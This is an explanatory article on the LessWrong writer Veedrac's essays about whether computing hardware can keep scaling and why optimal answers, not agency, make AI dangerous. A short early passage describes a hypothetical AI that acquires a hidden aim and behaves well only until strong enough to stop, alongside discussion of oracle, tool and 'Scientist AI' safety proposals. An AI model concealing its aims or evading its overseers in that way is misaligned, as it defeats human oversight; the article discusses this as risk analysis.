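# Veedrac on the room left for computing hardware and on why optimality makes AI dangerous

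## The two essays and the views they answer

Veedrac is a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and is known there chiefly for two essays. In *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, posted on 11 December 2021, Veedrac argued that neither physics nor money would soon stop AI systems from growing. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, posted on 2 April 2022, Veedrac argued that the danger of advanced AI comes from how good its answers are, and that systems with goals are only the way that danger turns into harm. Veedrac later graded the first essay claim by claim in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*.

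LessWrong also collects years of Veedrac's comments under the title *All of Veedrac's Comments + Replies*. The views in them are fairly close to those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher best known for arguing that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone. Veedrac thinks Yudkowsky had the stronger case in his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, but was plainly wrong to dismiss large, simple neural networks.

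Both essays came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People arguing about AI at the time mostly had in mind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a neural network that continues whatever text a user gives it. Veedrac first argued against the view, reasonable in 2021, that such networks were unlikely to get much larger, and then against the view that a text predictor was about the safest kind of AI anyone could build.

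### The case for a wall

A processor calculates with transistors, microscopic electrical switches printed onto a silicon wafer. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, observed from four data points that the number of transistors one could cheaply put on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years. According to LessWrong's reference page on *Moore's Law*, the often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from a separate claim about overall performance by David House, another Intel executive. Veedrac uses "Moore's Law" to mean the regular doubling of transistor density on the most advanced manufacturing process of the day, and puts the doubling period at 2.5 years.

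Through the 1980s and 1990s, transistors got faster as they got smaller, a pattern engineers call Dennard scaling. This broke down in the mid-2000s, and each new manufacturing process since then has fit many more transistors on a chip but made them only slightly faster. An ordinary processor gains little from the extra transistors because it works through its instructions one after another, so manufacturers now use some of them to add cores. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models, can use the extra transistors more directly because they do many similar calculations at once.

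Computers also need memory to hold data. DRAM, a computer's main working memory, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, with a transistor controlling access to it. SRAM stores each bit in a small circuit of transistors on the processor chip. It is faster but takes up more room, because a transistor loses its state when its input goes away, so the circuit has to keep feeding the state back to itself. SRAM should shrink along with transistors, but DRAM also depends on its capacitors, and its long fall in price had stalled around 2010.

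By late 2021, somebody who expected AI to run out of hardware had good evidence. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the GPU maker Nvidia, had said that Moore's law was over, and according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later* he still says so. A weightier warning came from the engineers who compile the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the chip industry's shared forecast of future manufacturing. They projected a minimum size below which a transistor stops being useful, however finely a factory can print. This concerned them more than delays to the machines that print finer patterns, which had happened before without breaking the trend. They also expected the wiring's half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) to reach 8 nanometres in 2028. From about then on, they expected the industry to stack circuits in layers because it could no longer shrink them.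 One reader of Veedrac's essay commented that manufacturers were already testing the limits of silicon in the laboratory, and that 2028 was just how long it would take them to roll out what they had.

Each generation of chip factory also cost more than the one before, and a leading factory could cost as much as $20 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, expected to spend $100 billion on new capacity in three years.

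Meanwhile, demand from AI was growing too fast for Moore's law to match. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-2, released about a year earlier, and only a few companies could afford to work at that size. Some of this growth came from labs' one-time move from one machine, or a few, to whole data centres. After that, they needed new hardware to grow further, whether better chips or bigger and more expensive buildings. If transistor density doubled every 2.5 years, it would grow only about fivefold in the six years to 2028.

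It was natural to infer that shrinking had more or less stalled, that building outwards would cost too much, and that AI could not go much further by scale, certainly not soon and possibly not ever. The fate of Dennard scaling made this easier to believe, since it shows that an exponential trend in physical devices can stop abruptly after holding for decades. Veedrac accepts that precedent, and also accepts that Moore's law will end, possibly suddenly.

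The weaker step comes later in the argument. The size of the smallest useful transistor limits how many transistors fit side by side on a flat chip. It does not determine how many layers a factory can stack, what other kinds of memory might work, or how many chips a rich enough buyer can wire together. Veedrac's answers on chips, memory and money all rely on this.

### An AI with nothing to pursue

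If computers do keep getting more powerful, one can still hope that a very capable AI need not have any goals. Most of the older fears about AI are about agents, which here means systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal. In one such fear, developers train a system to win at chess, but it acquires a different aim that happened to go along with winning, and it behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. The developers cannot inspect the system to find out which aim it acquired.

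One proposal for making AI safe is to build it without an aim. An oracle AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have been the first to suggest for this purpose, only answers questions. A tool AI is similar, and only computes and displays results for people to use.

Holden Karnofsky, then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in 2012, in a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. His model was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. Karnofsky described agents and tools almost as two short programs. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives. He argued that people already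 build most software as tools, and he thought the institute's warnings depended on assuming that AI would be built as an agent.

The history of chess engines gives this some support. They became superhuman at chess but still only play chess, and one can imagine an engine of unlimited strength that still couldn't drive a car. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, recalls that in 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat the best chess players would also be clever enough to give up chess for philosophy. Alexander uses "tool AI" more narrowly than Karnofsky did, to mean a system that does one specific thing very well, and his example depends largely on that narrowness. Google Maps and a chess engine are safe partly because they don't act and partly because they deal only with roads or chess. A general question-answerer has only the first of these protections.

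That protection still has some value. A powerful agent is frightening because it selects its outputs to bring about an outcome even if people try to prevent it, so its outputs have to vary with what those people are about to do. An oracle that simply gives the best answer it can find has no such reason to work around its user, who can read the answer and reject it. Critics therefore go too far when they reply that an oracle whose advice people follow is as much an agent as anything else because its plans get carried out either way.

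In 2025 the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more detailed version of the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations and take no actions in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include an explicit measure of their own uncertainty, to keep the system from settling on one confident but mistaken explanation. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to use it for science, including research on AI safety. They also want it to serve as a guardrail by estimating the risk of what another, agentic AI is about to do. The same year, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

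A familiar objection to all such proposals is that agents will outcompete tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that a system confined to pure computation will be less intelligent, less efficient and worth less money than one that acts on its own and learns from acting. If Gwern is right, people will build agents anyway. But this objection is about competition, not about whether tools are as safe as their advocates say.

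In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), Veedrac rejects an assumption shared by both sides of the usual debate about oracles, that the danger comes from what a system wants. As Veedrac describes it, the debate goes roughly like this. Someone proposes an oracle because an oracle doesn't mean to hurt anyone. Someone else replies that wanting to give good answers is already a goal. The first person says that this oracle doesn't want to give good answers, it just does. They then discuss whether anyone can ensure that, or whether a system with so little agency would be too stupid to matter. In a later comment, Veedrac said the essay was aimed at attempts to make a capable system safe, when it does not share its makers' values, by blocking particular ways its problem-solving could do harm.

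### A parenthesis and a burning building

The immediate prompt was a bracketed remark in Alexander's January 2022 review of a long written dialogue between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on much, including that a sufficiently advanced AI could destroy the world. They disagreed about whether a limited system could be strong enough to do something decisive, such as preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI, without being dangerous itself.

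Ngo asked Yudkowsky to consider a planner that is given a goal and a description of a real or imaginary situation, and outputs a plan for reaching the goal from there. Alexander's example is a system that would plan the defeat of Voldemort in the Harry Potter books as readily as the end of world hunger, without caring about either. Ngo thought a system whose plans would achieve a goal if somebody carried them out was different from one that is trying to achieve goals in its actual situation. He called both kinds of system "consequentialist". Alexander, worried that readers would think of moral philosophy, added in parentheses that both sides meant "agent-like" by the word.

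Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that such a planner was a coherent idea and would be somewhat less dangerous than an agent. But he argued that giving it the real world as its hypothetical would recreate the dangerous system, without any change to the planner's internals. He said the difference was "only one line of outer shell command", which connects the planner's output to something that executes it. Karnofsky's two short programs also differ by a single line, but he found that reassuring. Yudkowsky also argued that reading the plan first would not help much if it called for nanomachines, because hardly anyone can tell from a nanomachine's design what it will do.

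Veedrac offered the essay as an explanation inspired by the parenthesis, not directly as a criticism of it. The gloss conflates being an agent with representing consequences, which Veedrac wants to keep separate. The language model in the 2022 essay, which answers a request for paperclips with a short program, is not agent-like when it answers. It has no aim in the world and only a vague idea of its own circumstances. But to write the program, it had to represent what would happen if someone ran it and how the result bore on the question. Veedrac calls this "some core shards of consequentialism" and argues that a system with them can produce dangerous output without being an agent.

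Veedrac credits the idea to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump that repeatedly resets time until an outcome specified by its owner occurs. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The owner can't explain "save her" to a machine, and so specifies that she should end up far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The pump, which has no mind or malice, selects a future that fits the specification, but the specification leaves out most of what people care about.

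According to Veedrac, the two essays differ over search. The Outcome Pump searches possible futures for one that qualifies, and Veedrac takes this kind of search to be central to Yudkowsky's idea of AI risk, with the caveat "as I understand it". In Veedrac's own story, search occurs at only two points. The first is training, which searches for a network that predicts text well by using backpropagation to adjust the network's parameters and reduce its errors. Nobody can get hurt at that stage. The second is the program that the model writes, which may search once somebody runs it. The model itself just gives a very good answer. Veedrac is worried about optimality, meaning how close an output comes to the best possible answer, and this worry applies whether or not anything is pursuing a goal.

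A commenter under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* suggested that Yudkowsky treats optimality and agency as the same thing. Veedrac disagreed, and read Yudkowsky as distinguishing something that training has made good at a task from something that is itself optimising. Veedrac chose the essay's example largely to rule out the second kind. Still, Veedrac's view is closer to Yudkowsky's than this suggests. Yudkowsky had already told Ngo that the danger came from "the structure of planning" and not from any concern with the real world, which is close to the claim in Veedrac's title. Veedrac goes further by removing the planner too, or almost removing it, since a model that foresees what a program will do when somebody runs it is doing at least a little planning.

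## Whether chips and memory can keep improving

Veedrac first answered the pessimists with a graph of transistor density on the leading chips of the last 50 years. Density doubled every 2.5 years and stayed close to that trend, even though manufacturers redesigned the transistor several times and the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns came many years late. Veedrac also quoted an article from around 2000 that already called the coming death of Moore's law an industry joke, and density had grown about 300-fold since. Veedrac took this as a reason to want better evidence for the next alarm than for the earlier ones, not as proof that the trend would continue. Veedrac forecast business as usual until about 2028.

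### Density since 2021

The doubling time is right. Intel's 4004 processor had 188 transistors per square millimetre in 1971 and Apple's M1 had about 134 million in 2020, a roughly 700,000-fold increase, or 19.5 doublings in 49 years. The 2021 essay also puts the total growth over 50 years at more than 30 million-fold. That is too high, since 20 doublings come to only about one million-fold, but the error doesn't affect the forecast. Veedrac may have used the growth in transistors per chip, which is nearer 25 million-fold (from 2,250 on the 4004 to 57 billion on Apple's M1 Max) because chips also got bigger.

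Chip density has fallen well short of the forecast. Five years after the M1, two more doublings should have made the densest chips four times as dense, but in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac found a gain of about 35%. Veedrac points out that the M1 was already above the trend, but to explain the whole shortfall, it would have had to be three times as dense as the trend, or four years ahead of it. Veedrac also observed that density has often fallen below the trend just before a major new process, and at the time nobody had yet released a chip made on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2.

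Those chips are now on sale. *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones*, from Electronics For You, explains that "2 nm" is a label for a generation of manufacturing and not the size of any part of the transistor. Apple's A20 Pro, which uses N2, came out on 18 September 2026 (Sokolovsky 2026, *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs*). The transistor count on that specification sheet is blank, so the chip's density is still unknown. But TSMC says N2 is a little more than 15% denser than its 3-nanometre process. The densest 3-nanometre chip in Veedrac's comparison seems to be Apple's A17 of 2023, at 183 million transistors per square millimetre. Adding 15% gives about 210 million, or 1.6 times the M1's density after nearly six years, whereas the trend would have given five times.

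All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* gives a much higher figure for N2. It cites a TechInsights analysis that puts N2 at 313 million transistors per square millimetre, against 238 million for Intel's rival process and 231 million for Samsung's. These densities are for tightly packed logic circuits, while the M1's 134 million is for a whole chip, which also includes memory and analogue circuits, so the figures aren't comparable. Even if they were, 313 million would be less than half of what the trend required.

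In 2021, Veedrac told a commenter to expect progress to about match the IRDS roadmap until 2028, as if the roadmap and the trend line were the same forecast, but the roadmap predicted much slower progress. In IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), the roadmap's engineers expected the area of a whole chip to shrink by 20% per generation before 2025, and by 28% on average over the six generations from 2020 to 2034. Five reductions of 28% would make circuits about five times as dense by 2034, while doubling every 2.5 years would make them nearly 50 times as dense. The engineers, whose warning Veedrac was arguing against, made the more accurate forecast. The industry has since gone through two generations, and two reductions of 20% would make circuits 1.56 times as dense, which is almost exactly what TSMC seems to have delivered.

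They have also postponed some of their targets. The roadmap that projected a wiring half-pitch of 8 nanometres for 2028 now projects it for 2033, and 7 nanometres for 2034. This was always one of the harder targets. In its lithography chapter, IRDS (2020) marked most line widths as having known manufacturing solutions, but not the half-pitch for 2028.

The roadmap's engineers lean towards reading the delay as a sign that manufacturers keep finding easier things to do first, rather than as a plateau. They credit better packaging and designing circuits and manufacturing processes together, which saves area without finer lines. For example, a factory can move the power wiring to the back of the chip. Veedrac compares this to the long wait for EUV, when manufacturers printed each layer in several passes with the machines they had. The end date has also moved before. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap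 Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported on an earlier IRDS white paper that expected this kind of shrinking to continue only until 2024.

Veedrac leaves the question open, but the density figures partly settle it. A measurement of transistors per square millimetre already reflects any area that clever design has saved. If the easier options had made up for the missing shrinkage, density would still be near the line. Packaging is different because it can improve a computer without making any one chip denser.

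#### The SRAM wall

Much of the shortfall comes from SRAM, which should have kept shrinking along with transistors but stopped. The SRAM cell in TSMC's main 3-nanometre process is the same size as the one in its 5-nanometre process. If half of a chip's area is SRAM and the logic in the other half doubles in density, the chip shrinks to three-quarters of its old area, which makes it only a third denser overall.

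SRAM scaling recovered slightly with N2. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports that the area of a cell fell from 0.021 to 0.0175 square micrometres, so 20% more cells fit in the same space. Finished memory arrays improved by only 13%, from 33.55 to 38 megabits per square millimetre, according to PC Gamer's *New details of TSMC's next-gen N2 chip tech aren't totally stellar*. An array also needs circuits to read and write the cells, and these take up about a third of the space. SemiWiki, a site about the chip industry, gives 25 megabits per square millimetre for the 7-nanometre generation, which reached phones in 2018. SRAM has therefore become about 1.5 times as dense in eight years, while the trend would have made it nine times as dense. In the retrospective, Veedrac stands by most of the 2021 summary but faults it for missing how critical the SRAM wall would be.

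#### What comes next, and what it means for AI

Nothing on the manufacturers' schedules would restore the old pace by 2028. TSMC expects its next process, A16, to increase density by up to 10%, and plans to start producing its successor, A14, in 2028. A design called a CFET, which stacks the two complementary types of transistor, could bring a larger gain. An analyst at SemiWiki expected CFETs around 2029 and thought they would nearly halve the size of an SRAM cell. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the Belgian research institute imec now expects to need CFETs only in about seven years, and expects one of the main transistor dimensions to stop shrinking in 2030.

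AI chips got much faster anyway. In 2021 Veedrac compared Nvidia's RTX 3090 with a 2011 card and found that it had 9.4 times the transistors and ran games 5.4 times as fast, so on a logarithmic scale speed grew about three-quarters as much as transistor count. Veedrac expected AI performance to scale at least as well, because AI calculations are more regular than a game's. By 2025, AI performance had grown so quickly that Veedrac could no longer isolate the contribution of transistor density. Designers had given large parts of their chips to systolic arrays, grids of simple multipliers that pass results straight to their neighbours. They also used more silicon. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin accelerator reaches 336 billion transistors partly by joining two dies, each as large as the printing machines allow.

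So Veedrac was wrong about density but right that AI hardware would keep improving, though partly for other reasons. Designers can gain only once from dedicating chips to matrix multiplication, and the 2021 essay described the move to specialised hardware as a one-time transition.

### How much room physics leaves

Veedrac's second argument is based on how small and how tightly packed transistors could be in principle, rather than on the trend. Veedrac warns that many of the numbers are rough estimates.

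Veedrac started from a 2021 GPU with about 50 million transistors per square millimetre and took the roadmap to imply about 1 billion by 2028, a factor of 20. Products already on sale had achieved some of that increase, since the M1 was 2.7 times as dense as those GPUs. The rest now looks very optimistic for 2028. The SemiWiki forecast for logic circuits, including CFETs, is about 757 million per square millimetre in 2034.

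Veedrac then considers stacking layers, assuming that each is a thin chip 40 micrometres thick, so that 100 of them make a block 4 millimetres high. If the block measures 30 by 30 millimetres, each layer holds 9×10¹¹ transistors and the block holds about 100 trillion. Veedrac puts this at about 50 times as many transistors as in Cerebras's CS-2, a machine built around a single chip the size of a silicon wafer. The Cerebras chip has 2.6 trillion transistors, however, so the ratio is nearer 35.

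Even that block would be mostly inert silicon. It contains about 2×10²³ atoms, or 2×10⁹ for every transistor. At 10⁹ transistors per square millimetre, each transistor occupies a square about 120 atoms on a side, but the layer beneath it is more than a thousand times as thick as the square is wide. If the transistor could be built in a cube 120 atoms on a side, it would need about 2×10⁶ atoms. A tenfold allowance for wiring and power brings that to 2×10⁷, a hundredth of the number in the block. DNA stores data with around 50 atoms per bit. Veedrac mentions it to show how far electronics is from the smallest thing that works, not to suggest computing with DNA.

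The arithmetic is correct, and it rebuts the claim that physics forbids much denser computers. But it gives no reason to think that anyone can make one, or make one at a price worth paying. Veedrac acknowledges this about the cube, which isn't based on any particular technology. The essay's precedent for stacking is flash memory, which Intel was already selling with 144 layers. But flash makers can cut holes through a whole stack at once and form a cell at every level, whereas a processor needs its own pattern on each layer. IRDS (2023) warns that if manufacturers switch from shrinking transistors to stacking them, they will have to cut EUV defects per exposure about tenfold with each generation, many times faster than they do now. Bonding finished chips together, as in Veedrac's block, avoids some of this because a factory can throw out the bad ones first. But the factory still has to make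 and pay for 100 chips, so this kind of stacking doesn't make each transistor cheaper the way shrinking did.

Heat is the other difficulty. In the 2020 roadmap's calculation, stacking circuits while holding power per unit of area constant lowers the average clock speed from a nominal 3.1 gigahertz in 2020 to 0.8 gigahertz by 2034. Veedrac proposes running cooling channels through the stack, which engineers have demonstrated. In the retrospective, Veedrac calls large gains from 3D stacking still too speculative to judge, which seems fair.

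### Memory

DRAM worried Veedrac more than transistors did. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a capacitor, which is a pair of conducting surfaces with a thin insulator between them. To read the bit, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire and measures a small change in voltage. With too little charge, the change is too small to detect, and thinner wires make this worse because they have more resistance. So the charge has to stay about the same as the cell shrinks. The amount a capacitor can hold depends on the area of its surfaces, so manufacturers have made capacitors narrower and much taller. Veedrac expected the ratio of height to width to approach 100 to 1 fairly soon. One reader with evident experience of the problem added that the insulating material and the voltage it can withstand set a minimum diameter, and that the industry had found the best materials a while ago.

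This already showed in prices. The same reader estimated that a core of Amazon's Graviton 2 server processor cost about $5 and the accompanying memory about $12.

Veedrac predicted that some other memory with much better prospects would displace traditional DRAM, "likely this decade", and that several might. Veedrac argued that almost any tiny switch can serve as memory if a computer can set and read it electrically, and that the industry was trying a great many. The example was NRAM, which is made from a slurry of carbon nanotubes that an electrical signal pushes together or apart. Its developer, Nantero, expected 640 megabits per square millimetre in each layer, about twice the density of the best DRAM then on the way, and up to 128 layers. Veedrac acknowledged that NRAM itself might well fail.

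Veedrac's example of eight layers of NRAM covering the Cerebras chip overstates the capacity, which it gives as 240 terabytes. At 640 megabits per square millimetre, eight layers of 46,225 square millimetres would hold about 240 terabits, or 30 terabytes. The Cerebras chip had 40 gigabytes of SRAM, so the improvement would have been about 740-fold, not 6,000-fold. That is still large enough to support Veedrac's point.

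The prediction has held up less well than the arithmetic. By the time of the retrospective, there was little news of most of the new memory technologies of 2021, especially after 3D XPoint, which had seemed furthest along, was discontinued. The IRDS engineers had also considered 3D XPoint promising because adding layers was relatively cheap. DRAM kept improving by about a factor of two per decade, which is slow but faster than Veedrac had expected. Its most likely successor is now 3D DRAM, in which manufacturers build many layers of redesigned cells into one chip. In the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on today's AI chips, they instead stack several more or less ordinary DRAM chips.

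Veedrac concludes from this that the most boring solution to a problem is usually the most likely, and that ten candidate technologies help less than one would think when nearly all new nanotechnologies fail. The boring solution here was to stack DRAM cells. In 2020 the IRDS engineers wrote that manufacturers would do this if shrinking DRAM stopped being profitable, but the 2021 essay mentioned it only in passing. The ten candidates would give good odds of at least one success only if their chances were independent. Each had to beat DRAM on price, against manufacturers with decades of practice, so whatever made one fail was likely to make the others fail too.

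The prediction technically has until 2030 to come true. 3D DRAM might half count if it arrives by then, since its cells would be new but it would still be DRAM. Veedrac still thinks the underlying argument is sound, because memory can improve in principle and people will look for a way if they need it badly enough. The industry does need better memory. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* describes large language models as limited by memory, which has lagged behind processing by a factor of two or more, and proposes bonding DRAM directly onto processors. A report on the chip industry's main research conference of 2025, *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, describes customers who can't get enough DRAM and chipmakers who can't add capacity fast enough, while technical improvement has "slowed to a crawl".

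### Operations per joule

The best objection to the 2021 essay came from jacob_cannell, a LessWrong commenter who later wrote a long post on the energy efficiency of the brain. The essay had counted transistors and hardly mentioned energy, an omission Veedrac later regretted. According to jacob_cannell, GPU engineers already cared most about energy. If a new process doubles the number of transistors without halving the energy each one uses, a chip with the same power supply and cooling can't run them all at once. The extra transistors, called "dark silicon", have to stay idle much of the time. On this view, Moore's law could continue without helping AI much.

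Veedrac gave a 65% chance of about ten times more operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of about a hundred times more. In a later comment, he split the tenfold gain into about a factor of two from better transistors and a factor of five from circuits that multiply low-precision numbers.

Veedrac replied that GPUs run at speeds where a small gain in performance takes a lot more power. Doubling the power to a top desktop card makes it much less than twice as fast, and halving the power slows it only slightly. Laptops often use the same chips as desktops at much lower power, and get more work out of each joule. A designer with extra transistors can therefore run all of them a little slower. In the simplest model, a transistor's power grows with the clock speed times the square of the voltage, and the voltage must rise in proportion to the clock speed, so power grows as the cube of speed.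 With twice as many transistors and the same total power, each runs about 21% slower, and the whole chip does 1.6 times as much work.

This is a good answer to the claim that extra transistors were already useless, but it only holds up to a point, because transistors stop working reliably below a certain voltage. Veedrac conceded that exponential growth would quickly use up the remaining room for improvement, and did not expect efficiency to improve as steadily as density had. jacob_cannell left clock speeds out of the discussion because GPU clocks had barely changed for some time. They disagreed more about whether the limit had already been reached than about the future. Veedrac even claimed to be the more pessimistic of the two, if one ignored improvements in chip design.

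For the retrospective, Veedrac asked Anthropic's model Claude to grade the forecast. Claude estimated that operations per joule had grown about 2.9-fold so far and would reach roughly 8-fold by 2028 at the same rate. The second number looks a bit high. If the growth took place over the four years between the two essays, the same rate gives about 6.4-fold by the end of 2028. Getting 8 requires measuring the 2.9-fold growth from a chip of about 2020 to one of about 2024.

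Newer manufacturing should help. TSMC says N2 uses 30% less power than its 3-nanometre process at the same speed, and that A16 will save another 15 to 20%. Together these savings would allow about 1.7 times as many operations per joule, raising the figure from 2.9 to about 5. AI chips had also yet to move from 5 to 3 nanometres, so jacob_cannell's factor of two from better transistors looks about right or even low. A tenfold improvement by 2028 would still need considerable help from chip design.

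But the estimate of 2.9 is for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and AI chips now do much of their work with narrower numbers. jacob_cannell expected most of the gain to come from low-precision arithmetic, so a comparison at fixed precision leaves out much of what he predicted. If halving the width of the numbers doubles the operations per joule, going from 16 bits to 4 turns 2.9 into nearly 12, and he has already won. A 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and how much less depends on how much the rounding degrades the model. He didn't specify which kind of operation to count.

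## Whether larger machines will keep AI advancing

Even if chips had stopped improving in 2021, a rich enough buyer could still have bought more of them. Veedrac therefore also asked how large a computer money could buy and whether its parts would work together.

### What $10 billion buys

Veedrac imagined someone spending $10 billion to train one model, including $2 billion on silicon wafers. A wafer from the most advanced process cost about $20,000, so the buyer would get about 100,000 wafers and have $8 billion left to turn them into working computers. Cerebras, whose processors each take up a whole wafer, had talked about training a model with 100 trillion parameters in a year on 1,000 of these processors, provided the model could do without nine-tenths of its connections. Veedrac's buyer would have 100 times as many processors.

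As a check, Veedrac looked at Aurora, an American supercomputer then expected to cost $500 million and contain about 50,000 GPUs. Twenty Auroras would cost $10 billion and contain a million GPUs. Many buyers could afford this. NASA had spent well over $40 billion on its Space Launch System, and Elon Musk, who had an unusual belief in AI, was worth about $300 billion.

The price now looks too low. It allows only $100,000 for each wafer-scale machine. Veedrac knew that real ones cost far more, but put this down to Cerebras's small sales. A machine of that generation drew roughly 20 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would draw about 2 gigawatts. The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about half of that, and they cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI.)

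Funding grew anyway, and in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac's only comment on the claim that it could grow is "Yeah." Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expected about $650 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025 and $31 billion a decade ago. At that rate, they would spend Veedrac's $10 billion about every six days.

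Veedrac also thought that chips might become much cheaper to make. Manufacturers can cover television screens in circuitry at a low price per square millimetre because they can use simpler methods, such as inkjet printing. Those methods are too coarse for processors, but nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern into a soft material, can match the resolution of the best optical machines. Canon has since delivered its first nanoimprint tool. So far this hasn't made the leading AI chips cheaper, and Veedrac didn't predict when chip prices would fall.

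#### Electricity

One reader of the 2021 essay suspected that within ten years hardware would make up less than a tenth of the cost of training a giant model, with most of the rest going to electricity, upkeep and rent. Veedrac doubted that the balance would shift so far this decade, but accepted that energy might eventually become the main cost. Veedrac replied that builders can buy more energy. The 100,000 wafer-scale processors would need about as much power as the largest solar farms could produce in 2021. This comparison is a little generous, because a solar farm reaches full output only in strong sun and a training run continues through the night.

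Builders have now reached about half that figure at a single site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts in operation in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second, with 946 megawatts, although another Epoch AI page gives it 1,246, which would make it the largest.

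### Connecting the chips

Buying 100,000 processors is little use if they spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. This waiting is easier to avoid with neural networks because they work in layers, and each layer depends mostly on the output of the one before. Builders can put each layer on its own group of chips and arrange the groups in order, so that each passes its results to its neighbour. With this method, called pipeline parallelism, the first group can start on the next batch of text while the second works on the current one. In training, the corrections to the network travel back along the same route.

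Veedrac's main example was Dojo, a supercomputer that Tesla had just announced. Its D1 chip could do slightly more 16-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip at the time. Tesla placed 25 of these chips in a five-by-five grid called a tile and planned to connect 120 tiles. Each tile could send 9 terabytes a second in each of four directions. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each layer could have about one tile to itself.

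Veedrac then imagined 100 times as many tiles running a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3. Such a model might have only ten times as many layers, leaving about ten tiles per layer, few enough to place close together. If some data had to go further, an optical link could carry it 2 kilometres in about 10 microseconds. Even if that delay occurred at every one of 1,000 layers, it would total only about a hundredth of a second.

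This leaves out some of the traffic, because labs usually also train several copies of a model on different text and combine their corrections, which requires the copies to exchange a lot of data. That is a reason to buy faster links, which the industry has done. Veedrac reports in the retrospective that the ambitious link-speed targets cited in 2021 seem to have been met or exceeded.

Dojo itself failed. Veedrac regrets having emphasized it so much, but thinks the text holds up pretty well. Veedrac has heard that the chip failed for "funnier reasons than the ones you'd guess", but declined to repeat them when asked and said they weren't important. The failure of one company's chip is little evidence against the layout, and other companies have built much larger systems in compatible ways, mostly by expanding them step by step.

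Epoch AI measures these systems in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The largest site had 100,000 in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. However, not every record site is a single computer in Veedrac's sense, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre even if they are not networked together.

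### A computer the size of the moon

The 2021 essay ends with a thought experiment about how large a computer could get before the speed of light made it slower than a brain. Two phones float in space, each simulating one neuron, and communicate by laser. Veedrac assumed that neurons fire about 200 times a second, which leaves 1/200 of a second between firings. Light travels about 1,500 kilometres (a bit over 900 miles) in that time, so the phones could be that far apart before their messages took longer than Veedrac allowed for neighbouring neurons. Veedrac concluded that a computer would have to be about the size of the moon before distance became a disadvantage compared with biology.

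The moon is 3,474 kilometres across, so 1,500 kilometres doesn't quite reach from its centre to its surface, but it is close enough for an estimate this rough. The firing rate is a bigger problem. A commenter pointed out that the average neuron in the cortex fires much less often than 200 times a second, and linked to an estimate of about 0.16. Veedrac agreed, and guessed that 200 was an average peak rate. Using 0.16 instead would stretch the distance to nearly 1.9 million kilometres, about five times as far as the moon is from Earth.

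But the argument depends on how long a neuron's signal takes to arrive, which neither rate determines. A signal between neighbouring neurons takes about a millisecond, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time. That makes the computer the size of a small country rather than the moon, which is still far larger than any data centre. So Veedrac is right that signal delay is a very distant limit. But the argument doesn't cover how anyone would power, cool or pay for such a machine, and those limits are much closer.

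Veedrac says in the retrospective that the richest man in the world had recently "basically tweeted it as an actual plan". Veedrac presumably means Musk, who in late 2025 was promoting solar-powered AI satellites and a factory on the moon to build them. Satellites carrying chips look a lot like Veedrac's floating phones, but each satellite could answer users' requests independently, which is much easier than running one neural network across thousands of kilometres.

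### How much of the progress comes from hardware

This matters for AI only if more hardware makes AI better, which depends first on how much calculation the transistors provide. Veedrac expected AI performance to follow transistor density multiplied by clock frequency unless chip architecture changed greatly. It did, and Veedrac later called the claim "lost in the noise".

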